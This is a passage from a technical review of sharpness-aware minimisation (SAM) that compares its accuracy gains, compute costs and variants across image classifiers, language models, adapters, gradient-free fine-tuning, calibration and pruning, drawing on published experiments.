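Here ∇L is the gradient over the whole training set, and tr(V) is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and ∇L. Whole-set SAM lacks the last term. Reducing m from 128 to 8 makes that term 16 times larger. With normalisation, the penalty has no such simple form, but it still grows as m falls, under a mild assumption about the distribution of the gradients.

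Near the end of training, ∇L is small, so the last term dominates the penalty. For the usual classification loss, V is then close to the Hessian, so penalising the trace of V is roughly the same as penalising average curvature. This agrees with the trace result for batch size one and approximately extends it to larger groups.

Luo and colleagues measured the effect of m with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and batches of 128.

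| Method | Test accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-set SAM | 78.15% | not reported |
| Ordinary SAM (m = 128) | 78.90% | 13.56 |
| m = 64 | 79.35% | 26.44 |
| m = 32 | 80.02% | 49.87 |
| m = 16 | 80.47% | 92.22 |
| m = 8 | 80.72% | 175.45 |
| Reweighted SAM | 79.31% | 15.21 |

Accuracy rose steadily as the groups shrank. SGD with twice as many epochs scored 78.91%, so in this test ordinary SAM had no advantage over SGD at equal computation, and the whole gain over SGD came from using smaller groups. A single processor has to work through the groups one after another, so training with m = 8 took 13 times as long as ordinary SAM.

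Reweighted SAM, the paper's own method, is designed to get part of the benefit of a small m from a single perturbation per batch. It gives more weight to examples with large gradients. It estimates the size of each gradient by moving the network's parameters a tiny distance in a random direction and recording how much that example's loss changes. It matched m = 64 and took only 12% longer than ordinary SAM. The improvement over ordinary SAM was 0.41 percentage points here and 0.21 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. An estimate from a single random direction is crude, which may be one reason the method recovers so little of the improvement from m = 8.

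### What this means for large batches

When all the examples in a large batch share one perturbation (m equals the batch size), SAM loses most of its benefit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM lowered test error by only about 0.2 percentage points in this setting. In one comparison, SAM with batches of 1,024 had a test error of 6.80% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% on CIFAR-100, while plain SGD with batches of 128 had 6.17% and 25.06%. Part of that gap may come from the large-batch runs having fewer weight updates.

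The remedy is to keep m small while the batch grows. A batch of 4,096 spread over 32 processors gives m = 128 if each processor computes its own perturbation, which takes no more computation than sharing one. Moving a training run to fewer, larger processors raises m and may lower accuracy, even if the batch size, learning rate and ρ stay the same. Published gains from SAM are therefore hard to compare unless the papers state m. Foret and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks on eight processors, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion used one, so m would differ eightfold between the two papers even at equal batch sizes.

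## How much does SAM improve image classifiers?

In experiments published in 2026, SAM typically raised the test accuracy of convolutional networks by 1 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by less than 1 point on ImageNet, compared with ordinary training for the same number of epochs. Some gains in the original 2020 experiments were larger, reaching tens of points when many training labels were wrong.

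### The original experiments

Foret and colleagues replaced the optimiser in existing training recipes with SAM. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they trained each network five times from different random starting weights and averaged the test errors. To equalise compute, they also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs and reported the better result from the two training lengths.

The table shows test errors for some of these networks. AutoAugment alters the training images using automatically learned rules, and ShakeDrop randomly disturbs the outputs of some layers during training. Both are regularisation methods, which help prevent overfitting.

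| Network and training | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 200 epochs | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| WideResNet, 1,800 epochs, AutoAugment | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet, AutoAugment | 1.9% | 1.6% | 14.6% | 11.6% |
| PyramidNet, ShakeDrop | 2.5% | 2.1% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
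| PyramidNet, ShakeDrop and AutoAugment | 1.6% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 10.3% |

The 10.3% error in the last row was a record for CIFAR-100 without extra training data, but SGD reached 10.6% with the same network. SAM's gain tends to shrink when other regularisation is strong. For the PyramidNet on CIFAR-100, it falls from 5.1 percentage points with neither AutoAugment nor ShakeDrop to 3.0 with AutoAugment, 1.2 with ShakeDrop and 0.3 with both. Image alterations alone do not always shrink the gain. In the WideResNet trained for 1,800 epochs, SAM lowered the CIFAR-100 error by 2.8 points without AutoAugment and by 3.3 points with it.

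On ImageNet, Foret and colleagues trained three ResNets of increasing depth for 100, 200 and 400 epochs.

| Network | SGD, 100 epochs | SGD, 200 | SGD, 400 | SAM, 100 epochs | SAM, 200 | SAM, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.9% | 22.3% | 22.3% | 22.5% | 21.4% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 21.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 19.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 20.9% | 19.2% | 18.5% | 18.4% |

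At the best training length for each method, the ResNet-152 had an error of 18.4% with SAM and 20.3% with SGD. Error kept falling with longer SAM training, whereas with SGD it rose between 200 and 400 epochs for the two deeper networks. 100 epochs of SAM take about as much computation as 200 of SGD. In that comparison, SAM's error is 0.2 points higher for the ResNet-50, but 0.7 and 1.1 points lower for the ResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

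SAM also helped with fine-tuning, which continues training a network that has already learned from a larger dataset. When EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network, was fine-tuned to identify car models in photographs, SAM reduced its error from 4.93% to 4.04%. On CIFAR-10, where little error remained, SAM reduced it from 0.34% to 0.30%.

On ImageNet, the error was 11.39% with SAM and 11.8% without. The 11.8% seems to be the error of the starting network, which had an accuracy of 88.2%, rather than the error after fine-tuning without SAM. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training.

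### Training with wrong labels

Foret and colleagues randomly changed a fraction of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs. The table gives its accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and MentorMix is a more complex method specialised for wrong labels.

| Method | 20% of labels changed | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
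| MentorMix | 95.6% | 94.2% | 91.3% | 81.0% |
| SAM | 95.1% | 93.4% | 90.5% | 77.9% |
| Mixup | 93.0% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 70.2% |
| SGD | 84.8% | 68.8% | 48.2% | 26.2% |

SAM came close to MentorMix, a method designed for training with wrong labels, at every noise level, although SAM has no component specific to wrong labels. The MentorMix figures come from an earlier paper, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

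Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed 60% of the labels and found that SAM clearly beat ordinary training, but the network trained with SAM also began to fit the wrong labels later in the run. When many labels are wrong, SAM therefore needs early stopping, either by checking accuracy on separate validation images or by limiting the number of epochs.

In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) studied 1-SAM, the version of SAM with the largest gains. With 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, its best test accuracy was 17 points higher than SGD's. They argue that the flatness of the final minimum cannot explain this robustness, because test accuracy peaks in the middle of training, long before the loss settles.

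Their analysis splits each example's gradient into two factors. In a two-class problem with label t = +1 or −1 and network output f, the example pushes the weights in the direction

t · p · ∇f, where p = 1/(1 + exp(t·f))

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the class that doesn't match the label, so it is small for an example the network already fits well. The gradient of the output, ∇f, determines the direction of the push.

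Correctly labelled examples are in the majority and agree with one another, so the network fits them first. Their p then shrinks, so the wrongly labelled examples, which still have a large p, begin to dominate the updates, and test accuracy starts to fall.

In a linear model, ∇f is the input x and doesn't depend on the weights, so SAM can change only p. Its perturbation lowers t·f by ρ‖x‖. If this reduction is 1, p rises by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.047 to 0.119, for a well-fitted example with t·f = 3. For a badly fitted example with t·f = −3, p rises by only 3%, from 0.953 to 0.982. SAM therefore keeps the correctly labelled examples influential for longer. In simulations with 40% wrong labels, the best test accuracy rose steadily with ρ. SAM with one perturbation for the whole training set did no better than gradient descent.

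SAM also changes p in this way in neural networks, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had attributed its robustness in these networks to this effect. Baek and colleagues tested that explanation by applying the perturbation to one factor at a time. In a ResNet18, perturbing only p gave little improvement over SGD, whereas perturbing only ∇f kept almost all of SAM's gain.

To see what the perturbation of ∇f does, they analysed a two-layer linear network. There it acts roughly like a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights and inputs. The penalty limits the network's output, so the loss on correctly fitted examples stays higher and those examples continue to influence training. The last layer's weights and inputs also shrank markedly when the researchers trained a ResNet18 with SAM. Adding such a penalty to SGD improved accuracy substantially but did not match SAM, so the explanation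 is probably incomplete for deep networks.

### Vision transformers

SAM tends to help vision transformers more than ResNets on ImageNet. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) found that ordinary training left transformers at extremely sharp minima. Earlier work had made up for transformers' weak generalisation with huge pre-training datasets or heavy data augmentation. Transformers trained with SAM on ImageNet alone, without heavy augmentation, beat ResNets of similar size and speed. Chen and colleagues attributed the smoother loss under SAM to fewer active neurons in the first few layers.

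The gain varies between training recipes. In the ImageNet experiments covered earlier, SAM added 5.1 points for Liu, Mai and colleagues but only 2.0 for Ratchatorn and Tanaka, although both groups used the same type of transformer.

The advantage can disappear on small datasets. In *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small transformers on CIFAR-10, one dividing each image into patches 8 pixels wide and the other 16 pixels wide. They trained each with and without CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes the labels to match.

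| Transformer and training | Adam | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 8-pixel patches | 78.50% | 78.32% |
| 8-pixel patches, CutMix | 86.30% | 86.26% |
| 16-pixel patches | 68.33% | 68.68% |
| 16-pixel patches, CutMix | 75.16% | 76.54% |

Only the last row shows a difference clearly larger than the variation between runs. CutMix added about 7 to 8 points without SAM, which suggests that a lack of varied training images was a much bigger problem for these networks than sharpness. SAM gave a small but more consistent benefit when used to fine-tune a transformer already trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues report that it raised accuracy from 98.08% to 98.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.31% to 89.34% on CIFAR-100.

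### Are the resulting networks flatter?

Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet with and without SAM, leaving out batch normalisation because it makes the Hessian hard to interpret. At the end of training, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. The largest eigenvalue was up to 11.4 times the fifth largest without SAM, but only 2.6 times with it, so SAM left the curvature less concentrated in a single direction.

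*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared SAM with ordinary optimisers and with weight averaging, which needs no second gradient, on 42 image, text and graph tasks. The benefits of SAM and weight averaging depended on the dataset and the type of network.

On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, they found that SAM's top Hessian eigenvalue was about 2.5 times lower than SGD's, a much smaller reduction than in the original experiment. Averaging the weights along a SAM run made it 5.75 times lower than SGD's and gave the best test accuracy, so SAM and weight averaging can work together.

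Kaddour and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between SGD and SAM solutions that had started from the same initial weights. They found a high barrier, which showed that the two methods had ended up in different valleys. Zhou and colleagues had found no such barrier when they switched from SGD to SAM late in training. SAM thus seems able to reach a different valley if used from the start, or a flatter place in the same valley if used at the end.

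However, SAM stopped away from the centre of its valley. Moving a tenth of the way towards the SGD solution gave about twice the loss of moving the same distance in the opposite direction. This may be why averaging the weights helped.

Low curvature of the training loss does not guarantee low curvature of the test loss. Fu and colleagues tracked the top eigenvalue throughout training for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, again without batch normalisation. The lowest value on the training images was 667.4 with SGD and 50.0 with SAM. The lowest value on the test images was 797.8 with SGD and 978.7 with SAM. These minima are taken over entire runs, so they do not describe the final networks, but they cast doubt on the idea that SAM also flattens the test loss.

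### The gain in 2026

Three papers from 2026 tested SAM as a baseline for newer methods. The table shows test accuracy with SGD, followed by accuracy with SAM.

| Network and data | Wang and colleagues | Chen and Zhou | Fu and colleagues, with CutMix on CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.31% → 96.52% | 96.15% → 96.59% | 96.41% → 96.76% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.31% → 80.17% | 78.55% → 80.93% | 80.92% → 81.91% |
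| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.55% → 83.42% | – | 83.31% → 85.23% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.88% → 84.46% | – | 83.98% → 86.61% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.02% → 76.70% | – | 77.09% → 77.81% |

SAM improved every network in the table. Each team wanted its own method to beat SAM, so it had little reason to exaggerate SAM's advantage over SGD, but its tuning could still have favoured SAM. Chen and Zhou chose the learning rate and weight decay that suited SAM best, then used the same values for the other methods where feasible. Fu and colleagues searched over settings for each optimiser, which makes their comparison fairer.

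CutMix improved the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 about as much as SAM did. SGD with CutMix reached 80.92%, while SAM without CutMix reached 80.17% and 80.93% in the other two papers. Other differences in training could account for some of this. CutMix takes much less compute than SAM because it needs no second gradient. In the larger WideResNet and PyramidNet, SAM added 1.9 and 2.6 points on top of CutMix, almost exactly what it added without CutMix in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

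SAM helped more on some harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of Chen and Zhou's three networks by 4.4 to 5.8 points. Fu and colleagues trained an object detector from random weights on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The detector's average precision, a standard score for finding and naming objects, was 22.23 with SGD and 27.53 with SAM. They used default settings in this experiment, so better tuning of SGD might have narrowed the gap.

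### Does the gain survive equal computing time?

The previous table compares SAM and SGD at the same number of epochs, which gives SAM about twice as much computation. When Luo and colleagues doubled SGD's epochs, a ResNet-18 trained with SGD on CIFAR-100 matched ordinary SAM. But in the original CIFAR experiments, SAM kept its advantage even though SGD could train for twice as long.

The number of examples sharing a perturbation may explain much of the difference. Luo and colleagues used 128 for ordinary SAM, while the original CIFAR experiments, which ran on eight processors, used 32. When Luo and colleagues reduced the number from 128 to 32, SAM's accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

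SAM can also take longer than SGD when both use the same amount of computation. *Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (2026) describes training a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 with SAM on eight processors. SAM failed after about 30 epochs when it used 16-bit numbers to save time, so it had to run at higher precision. As a result, it took about four times as long as SGD for the same number of steps. Halving SAM's training from 200 to 100 epochs reduced its accuracy only from 83.04% to 82.49%, but the shorter run still took about twice as long as 200 epochs of SGD.

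Wang and colleagues' late switch from SGD to SAM takes less computation than using SAM throughout. Using SAM for only the last 40 of 200 epochs takes about as much computation as 240 epochs of SGD, compared with 400 for all 200 epochs of SAM. The late switch is probably less useful when many labels are wrong, because SGD may already have learned many of the wrong labels by then.

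## Does SAM help language models and other kinds of training?

SAM usually helps when fine-tuning a pretrained language model on a small dataset. In pretraining, ordinary SAM tends to reach a similar or higher loss than AdamW. It may still be useful there, because the resulting model loses less of its ability when its weights are later changed.

### Early gains in fine-tuning

Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, tested SAM on T5, a family of Google models that turn one piece of text into another. They fine-tuned published models of four sizes, each with and without SAM. To save time, they computed the perturbation from only 32 of the 128 examples in each batch, so training took about 25% longer instead of twice as long.

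The table shows scores without SAM, then with it. SuperGLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, which the models had to answer from memory.

| Model (number of weights) | SuperGLUE, all training data | SuperGLUE, 5% of the data | Natural Questions, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (77 million) | 67.7 → 68.4 | 50.2 → 51.9 | 12.4 → 13.1 |
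| Base (250 million) | 75.3 → 78.5 | 52.9 → 56.7 | 18.1 → 20.6 |
| Large (800 million) | 84.3 → 84.6 | 62.8 → 64.3 | 22.3 → 25.0 |
| XL (3 billion) | 87.2 → 89.1 | 75.9 → 77.0 | 27.5 → 28.8 |

SAM helped at every model size, and the gain did not shrink steadily as the models grew. For three of the four models, the SuperGLUE gain was larger with only 5% of the training data than with all of it. The gains were smaller on a multilingual question-answering test, where SAM raised the main score by less than one point.

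Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment only once and reported the best saved version of the model for each task, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. However, SAM improved the Base model's SuperGLUE score over ordinary fine-tuning at all seven radii they tried, from 0.02 to 0.4, with scores between 76.6 and 78.5, and luck is unlikely to explain all of that. Splitting the 32 examples into two or four groups, each with its own perturbation, did not help the language model, although smaller groups clearly improved image classifiers. The language model's scores differed by at most half a point, which is too little to interpret from single runs.

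### Two ways to make the loss less steep

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is low when the token that actually comes next has a high probability.

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, found that SAM, even with twice the compute, often produced worse language models than AdamW. They traced the problem to the way SAM lowers sharpness.

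A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show the idea. Let z be the score of the correct token minus the score of the wrong one. The model gives the wrong token the probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(z))

and the gradient of the loss is −p · ∇z, where ∇z describes how the score difference responds to each weight. The length of the gradient is therefore

p × ‖∇z‖

To a first approximation, SAM lowers the loss plus ρ times this length. It can shorten the gradient by lowering p or by lowering ‖∇z‖. Suppose p is 0.3 and ‖∇z‖ is 2, which gives a length of 0.6. If z rises from 0.85 to 1.73, p falls to 0.15 and the length to 0.3, but the scores are as sensitive to the weights as before. If ‖∇z‖ falls to 1 instead, the length is also 0.3, and the scores become less sensitive.

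Singh and colleagues found that in language modelling, SAM reduces measured sharpness mostly by changing the statistics of the scores and does little to smooth the function that produces them. They call this reduction "spurious". The ordinary loss already adjusts the scores to fit the text, so changing them further may make the fit worse.

Their remedy, Functional-SAM, blocks the first route. In the two-token example, ordinary SAM updates the weights with −p′ · ∇z′, where both factors are computed at the perturbed weights. Functional-SAM uses −p · ∇z′, computing the error p at the current weights and only the sensitivity ∇z′ at the perturbed ones. With a full vocabulary, p is a list of errors, one for each token.

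Baek and colleagues had split SAM's gradient in the same way for image classifiers, and perturbing only the sensitivity kept almost all of the gain. The same part of SAM may therefore help in both fields, and the other part may do much more harm in language modelling.

Functional-SAM reached a lower loss than AdamW and SAM in models of up to 1.2 billion weights, both with a fixed training length and when the amount of training text grew with the model. Singh and colleagues also tried preconditioning, which rescales the perturbation separately for each weight, much as Adam rescales its steps. This too reduced the spurious effect, and combining it with Functional-SAM gave the best results.

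The comparison used equal numbers of training steps, but a Functional-SAM step takes about twice the computation of an AdamW step. The results therefore show that a model can learn more from a fixed number of steps with Functional-SAM, but not that Functional-SAM beats AdamW when both use the same total computation. With AdamW, the extra computation could go towards training a larger model or training on more text.

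### A weaker starting model that forgets less

Developers nearly always modify a model after pretraining, so its loss at the end of pretraining is not the only thing that matters. Fine-tuning trains the model on new tasks but can make it lose some of the abilities it gained in pretraining. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, but the rounding also degrades the model.

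Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that flatness should limit both kinds of damage. If a modification moves the weights by Δ, and the pretrained model is close to a minimum, then

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · (curvature in the direction of Δ)

For rounding, this is close to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original argument for flat minima.

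Watts and colleagues used AdamW or SAM to pretrain models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on five datasets with a range of learning rates. The models pretrained with SAM had a similar or higher loss before fine-tuning, but they forgot less for the same amount of learning. For example, when a model of 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens was fine-tuned on computer code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM.

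SAM's advantage grew with longer pretraining. When Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, those trained with SAM still forgot less. This suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from SAM learning more slowly, which would act like stopping AdamW early. On three of the five datasets, further pretraining with AdamW eventually made forgetting worse, but this did not happen with SAM.

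SAM also reduced the damage from storing each weight in 4 bits. After 24 billion tokens of pretraining, this quantisation raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. After the longest pretraining runs, the increase was two to three times smaller with SAM.

The curvature explanation holds only roughly. SAM lowered the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, but the formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, and the error grew with longer pretraining. Curvature therefore served as an approximate upper limit on forgetting.

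Raising AdamW's peak learning rate also reduced forgetting and quantisation damage, as did shortening the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls. Both changes can raise the pretraining loss but, unlike SAM, neither needs a second gradient. Using SAM only in that final phase also limits the extra compute. When the phase made up 10% of training, this kept much of SAM's benefit and added about 10% to the compute.

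Watts and colleagues tested this late use of SAM on OLMo-2-1B, an openly published model with about a billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more tokens with either AdamW or SAM. The average benchmark score was 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM. They then fine-tuned both versions, choosing settings that gave the same loss on the new task.

| Later change to the model | Reduction in benchmark loss with SAM |
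|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (following instructions) | 35% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 40% |

Here "benchmark loss" means the drop in average score, in points. According to the paper's conclusion, SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on MusicPile, a dataset about music. MusicPile had been among the datasets where SAM helped the smaller models most, so it is not yet clear which later tasks benefit from SAM.

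None of these experiments shows that SAM is standard for training large language models. Watts and colleagues describe AdamW as the standard choice and cite the published recipes of OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama 3. Developers do not always publish how they train their strongest models, so we can't tell from these examples whether any leading laboratory uses SAM.

### Balancing the two halves of an adapter

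Many people fine-tune language models with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix W, the method trains two thin matrices X and Y and uses W + XYᵀ in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while X and Y together contain only 65,536 if each has eight columns.

Doubling X and halving Y leaves the product unchanged, so many pairs of factors give exactly the same model. *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* shows that SGD and SAM treat these pairs differently. It defines balancedness as

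B = ½ (‖X‖² − ‖Y‖²)

which is zero when the factors have the same size.

In the simplest case, the factors x and y are single numbers. Let q be the slope of the loss with respect to their product, so the gradient is qy for x and qx for y. Under SGD with very small steps, x changes at the rate −qy and y at the rate −qx. The imbalance B = (x² − y²)/2 therefore changes at the rate −qxy + qxy = 0, so it keeps its starting value.

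SAM evaluates the gradient after moving x by ρqy/‖g‖ and y by ρqx/‖g‖. The two terms no longer cancel, and for small ρ the rate of change of B is about

−2ρq²B/‖g‖

The minus sign means the imbalance shrinks. With full matrices it also tends to shrink, but SAM may stop before the two sizes are equal.

Balance is related to flatness. For the loss ½(xy − 1)², the top eigenvalue at a minimiser is x² + y². This is about 16 at (4, 0.25) but 2 at (1, 1), the balanced point that SAM approached in Si and Yun's experiment. Adapters usually start far from balance, because one factor starts at zero so that the product has no effect at first.

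The pull towards balance is strong when q is large and disappears when q reaches zero. Noisy examples keep the slopes large, so they have more influence on balance. This may help explain why SAM tends to do well on noisy data, although the theory does not directly predict test accuracy.

The same paper uses the result to design balancedness-aware regularisation (BAR), which shrinks the imbalance directly, without computing a second gradient. BAR avoids 95% of SAM's extra computation, and it improved the test performance of LoRA on three language models, the largest of which had 1.3 billion weights.

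### Fine-tuning from loss values alone

Gradient-free training saves memory because it does not store the intermediate results needed to work backwards through the network. Two recent methods combine it with a bias towards flat regions.

The first is ZEST, the tilted method of Gong and Li described earlier. At each step it measures the loss on both sides of the current weights along k random directions, which takes 2k loss evaluations, or 10 in their experiments with k = 5. ZEST gives each point a share equal to its exp(t × loss) divided by the total of these values across all the points. Along each direction, it then moves the weights away from the side with the larger share.

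Suppose the two losses along one direction are 1.2 and 1.0, and those along another are 0.8 and 0.6. The difference is 0.2 in both cases, so a standard gradient-free method moves equally far along each direction. With t = 5, ZEST moves about seven times as far along the first, because the loss there is higher. Giving more weight to higher losses is how ZEST approximates SAM, which minimises the loss at the worst nearby point.

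Gong and Li fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that reads and classifies text, on eight tasks with 512 examples per class. They repeated the experiment after changing 30% of the training labels. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight tasks. The ZEST results are for the simpler of two versions, and MeZO is the standard gradient-free method.

| Method | Uses gradients? | Correct labels | 30% wrong labels |
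|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Yes | 82.5% | 76.0% |
| SAM | Yes | 83.4% | 78.5% |
| MeZO | No | 76.5% | 66.1% |
| ZEST | No | 77.2% | 68.6% |

ZEST beat MeZO on all 16 tests, but it scored about 6 points below SAM with correct labels and 10 points below with wrong ones. The gap was smaller in some tests of OPT-1.3B, a model that generates text. On COPA, a multiple-choice test about cause and effect, this version of ZEST scored 78% and SAM 77%. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, ZEST scored 79.4 and SAM 84.3. ZEST is therefore mainly useful when memory is too limited to compute gradients.

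The second method, ZOSA, comes from *Zero-Order Sharpness-Aware Minimization* and follows SAM's two steps more closely. It draws m random directions u, whose entries are all +1 or −1, and estimates the gradient as the average of

[ L(w + su) − L(w) ] / s × u

where s is a small number. After the uphill move, it estimates the second gradient in the same way with m new directions. To set the length of the uphill move, ZOSA divides the first estimate by the spread of the measured losses, which is roughly proportional to the length of the true gradient.

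Each estimate takes m + 1 loss evaluations, and a full step uses two estimates, so it takes 2(m + 1). In tests on mathematical functions of 10,000 variables, m was 1,000 and a step took 2,002 evaluations. That many evaluations per step would take a very large amount of compute for a large language model.

For language tasks, ZOSA therefore left the model unchanged and adjusted only a short list of numbers that acts as part of the prompt. With 200 such numbers, it reached 89.1% accuracy on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The untuned model scored 79.8%, and SABO, an earlier gradient-free method that also searches for flat regions, scored 87.9%.

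ZOSA had a higher average score than SABO in 11 of 18 comparisons across six tasks and three prompt lengths. Some of the winning scores were still poor. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has only two possible answers, ZOSA reached at most 55.5%. The main comparison doesn't include a version of ZOSA without the uphill move, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from seeking flat regions.

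### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A classifier gives each answer a probability, which people often read as its confidence. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

In *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet and two vision transformers on ImageNet. They also applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a trained model's scores by a single number. They chose that number using a fifth of the validation images and tested on the rest.

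| Network and optimiser | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SGD | 76.97% | 3.39 | 1.80 |
| ResNet-50, SAM | 77.32% | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| ViT-S/32, AdamW | 65.03% | 9.11 | 2.63 |
| ViT-S/32, SAM | 69.21% | 3.04 | 1.18 |
| ViT-S/16, AdamW | 71.35% | 9.72 | 3.66 |
| ViT-S/16, SAM | 75.42% | 1.76 | 1.66 |

SAM reduced the calibration error of all three networks by more than half. Temperature scaling, which needs no retraining and takes almost no compute, removed much of the difference. For the ResNet-50, it reduced SAM's advantage from 1.87 points to 0.26. SAM kept a larger advantage with the transformers.

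Networks trained with SAM also remained better calibrated on damaged images, without temperature scaling. With impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, the ResNet-50's calibration error was 17.29 when trained with SGD and 6.92 when trained with SAM.

Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to SAM's perturbation, which makes the network less confident in the correct label. They show that minimising the loss at the perturbed weights resembles adding a reward for uncertainty, especially late in training when the network is very confident. This is consistent with Baek and colleagues' finding that SAM limits the size of the network's outputs. So SAM's influence on output scores, which seems to be a problem in language pretraining, may be useful when an image classifier is overconfident.

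### Networks with most weights removed

Pruning makes a network sparse by setting many of its weights to zero. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) studied how the perturbation radius should change as more weights are pruned, using ASAM, a version of SAM that perturbs larger weights more.

Their rule is to keep the average absolute perturbation constant, counting each removed weight as a perturbation of zero. If a fraction f of the weights has gone, the radius becomes approximately

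ρ / √(1 − f)

When 90% of the weights are zero, the radius is therefore about 3.2 times as large. The reason for this choice is debatable. Even with a fixed radius, each remaining weight moves about 3.2 times as far as before, because fewer weights share the perturbation. With the larger radius, it moves about 10 times as far.

Ueno and colleagues tested the rule on ResNet-50 networks with 80% or 90% of their weights removed, using four ways of choosing which weights to remove. They trained the networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes and tested them on both clean and damaged images. Changing only the radius rule raised average accuracy on damaged images in seven of the eight cases. The changes ranged from −0.52 to +0.80 percentage points and were mostly within the variation between runs.

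With 90% of the weights removed, the full method scored 43.17% on damaged images, compared with 39.36% for HAP, an earlier pruning method. Most of that gain comes from the new way of choosing weights to remove, which scored 42.88% with the old radius rule.

All these networks used some form of SAM, so the experiment does not measure what SAM adds to a pruned network. The sparse ResNet-32 described earlier gives a more direct comparison. SAM raised its accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, about as much as in ordinary convolutional networks.

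## Is the highest nearby loss too weak a measure of flatness?

SAM keeps the highest loss within distance ρ of the weights low, but some researchers argue that a network can meet this condition at a sharp minimum. Their criticism led to three methods. GSAM adds a step that lowers the zeroth-order sharpness R0 separately, GAM penalises steep slopes nearby, and C-Flat combines SAM with GAM for networks that learn one task after another. All three beat SAM in their developers' own tests, but the argument against R0 is only partly right. R0 can miss sharpness when the loss rises and falls several times within distance ρ, but at an ordinary minimum it ranks networks in the same order as the measure meant to replace it.

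### GSAM: a second goal for each step

A sharp minimum can have the same SAM objective value as a flat one, so Zhuang and colleagues made reducing R0 a second goal.

A simple way would be to minimise L + R0, the highest nearby loss, plus an extra multiple of R0, but these two goals can conflict. The gradient of R0 is roughly g′ − g, the gradient at the perturbed weights minus the gradient at the current weights, and a step against it can raise the highest nearby loss.

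GSAM avoids the conflict by splitting g into a part parallel to g′ and a part at right angles to it, g⊥. The update is

w ← w − η(g′ − α · g⊥)

where α is a small positive number. The weights move downhill along g′, as in SAM, and slightly uphill along g⊥. Raising the training loss on purpose looks odd, but R0 is the highest nearby loss minus the current loss. A small move at right angles to g′ leaves the highest nearby loss almost unchanged, so a rise in the current loss narrows the gap. GSAM needs no third gradient and takes hardly any longer than SAM.

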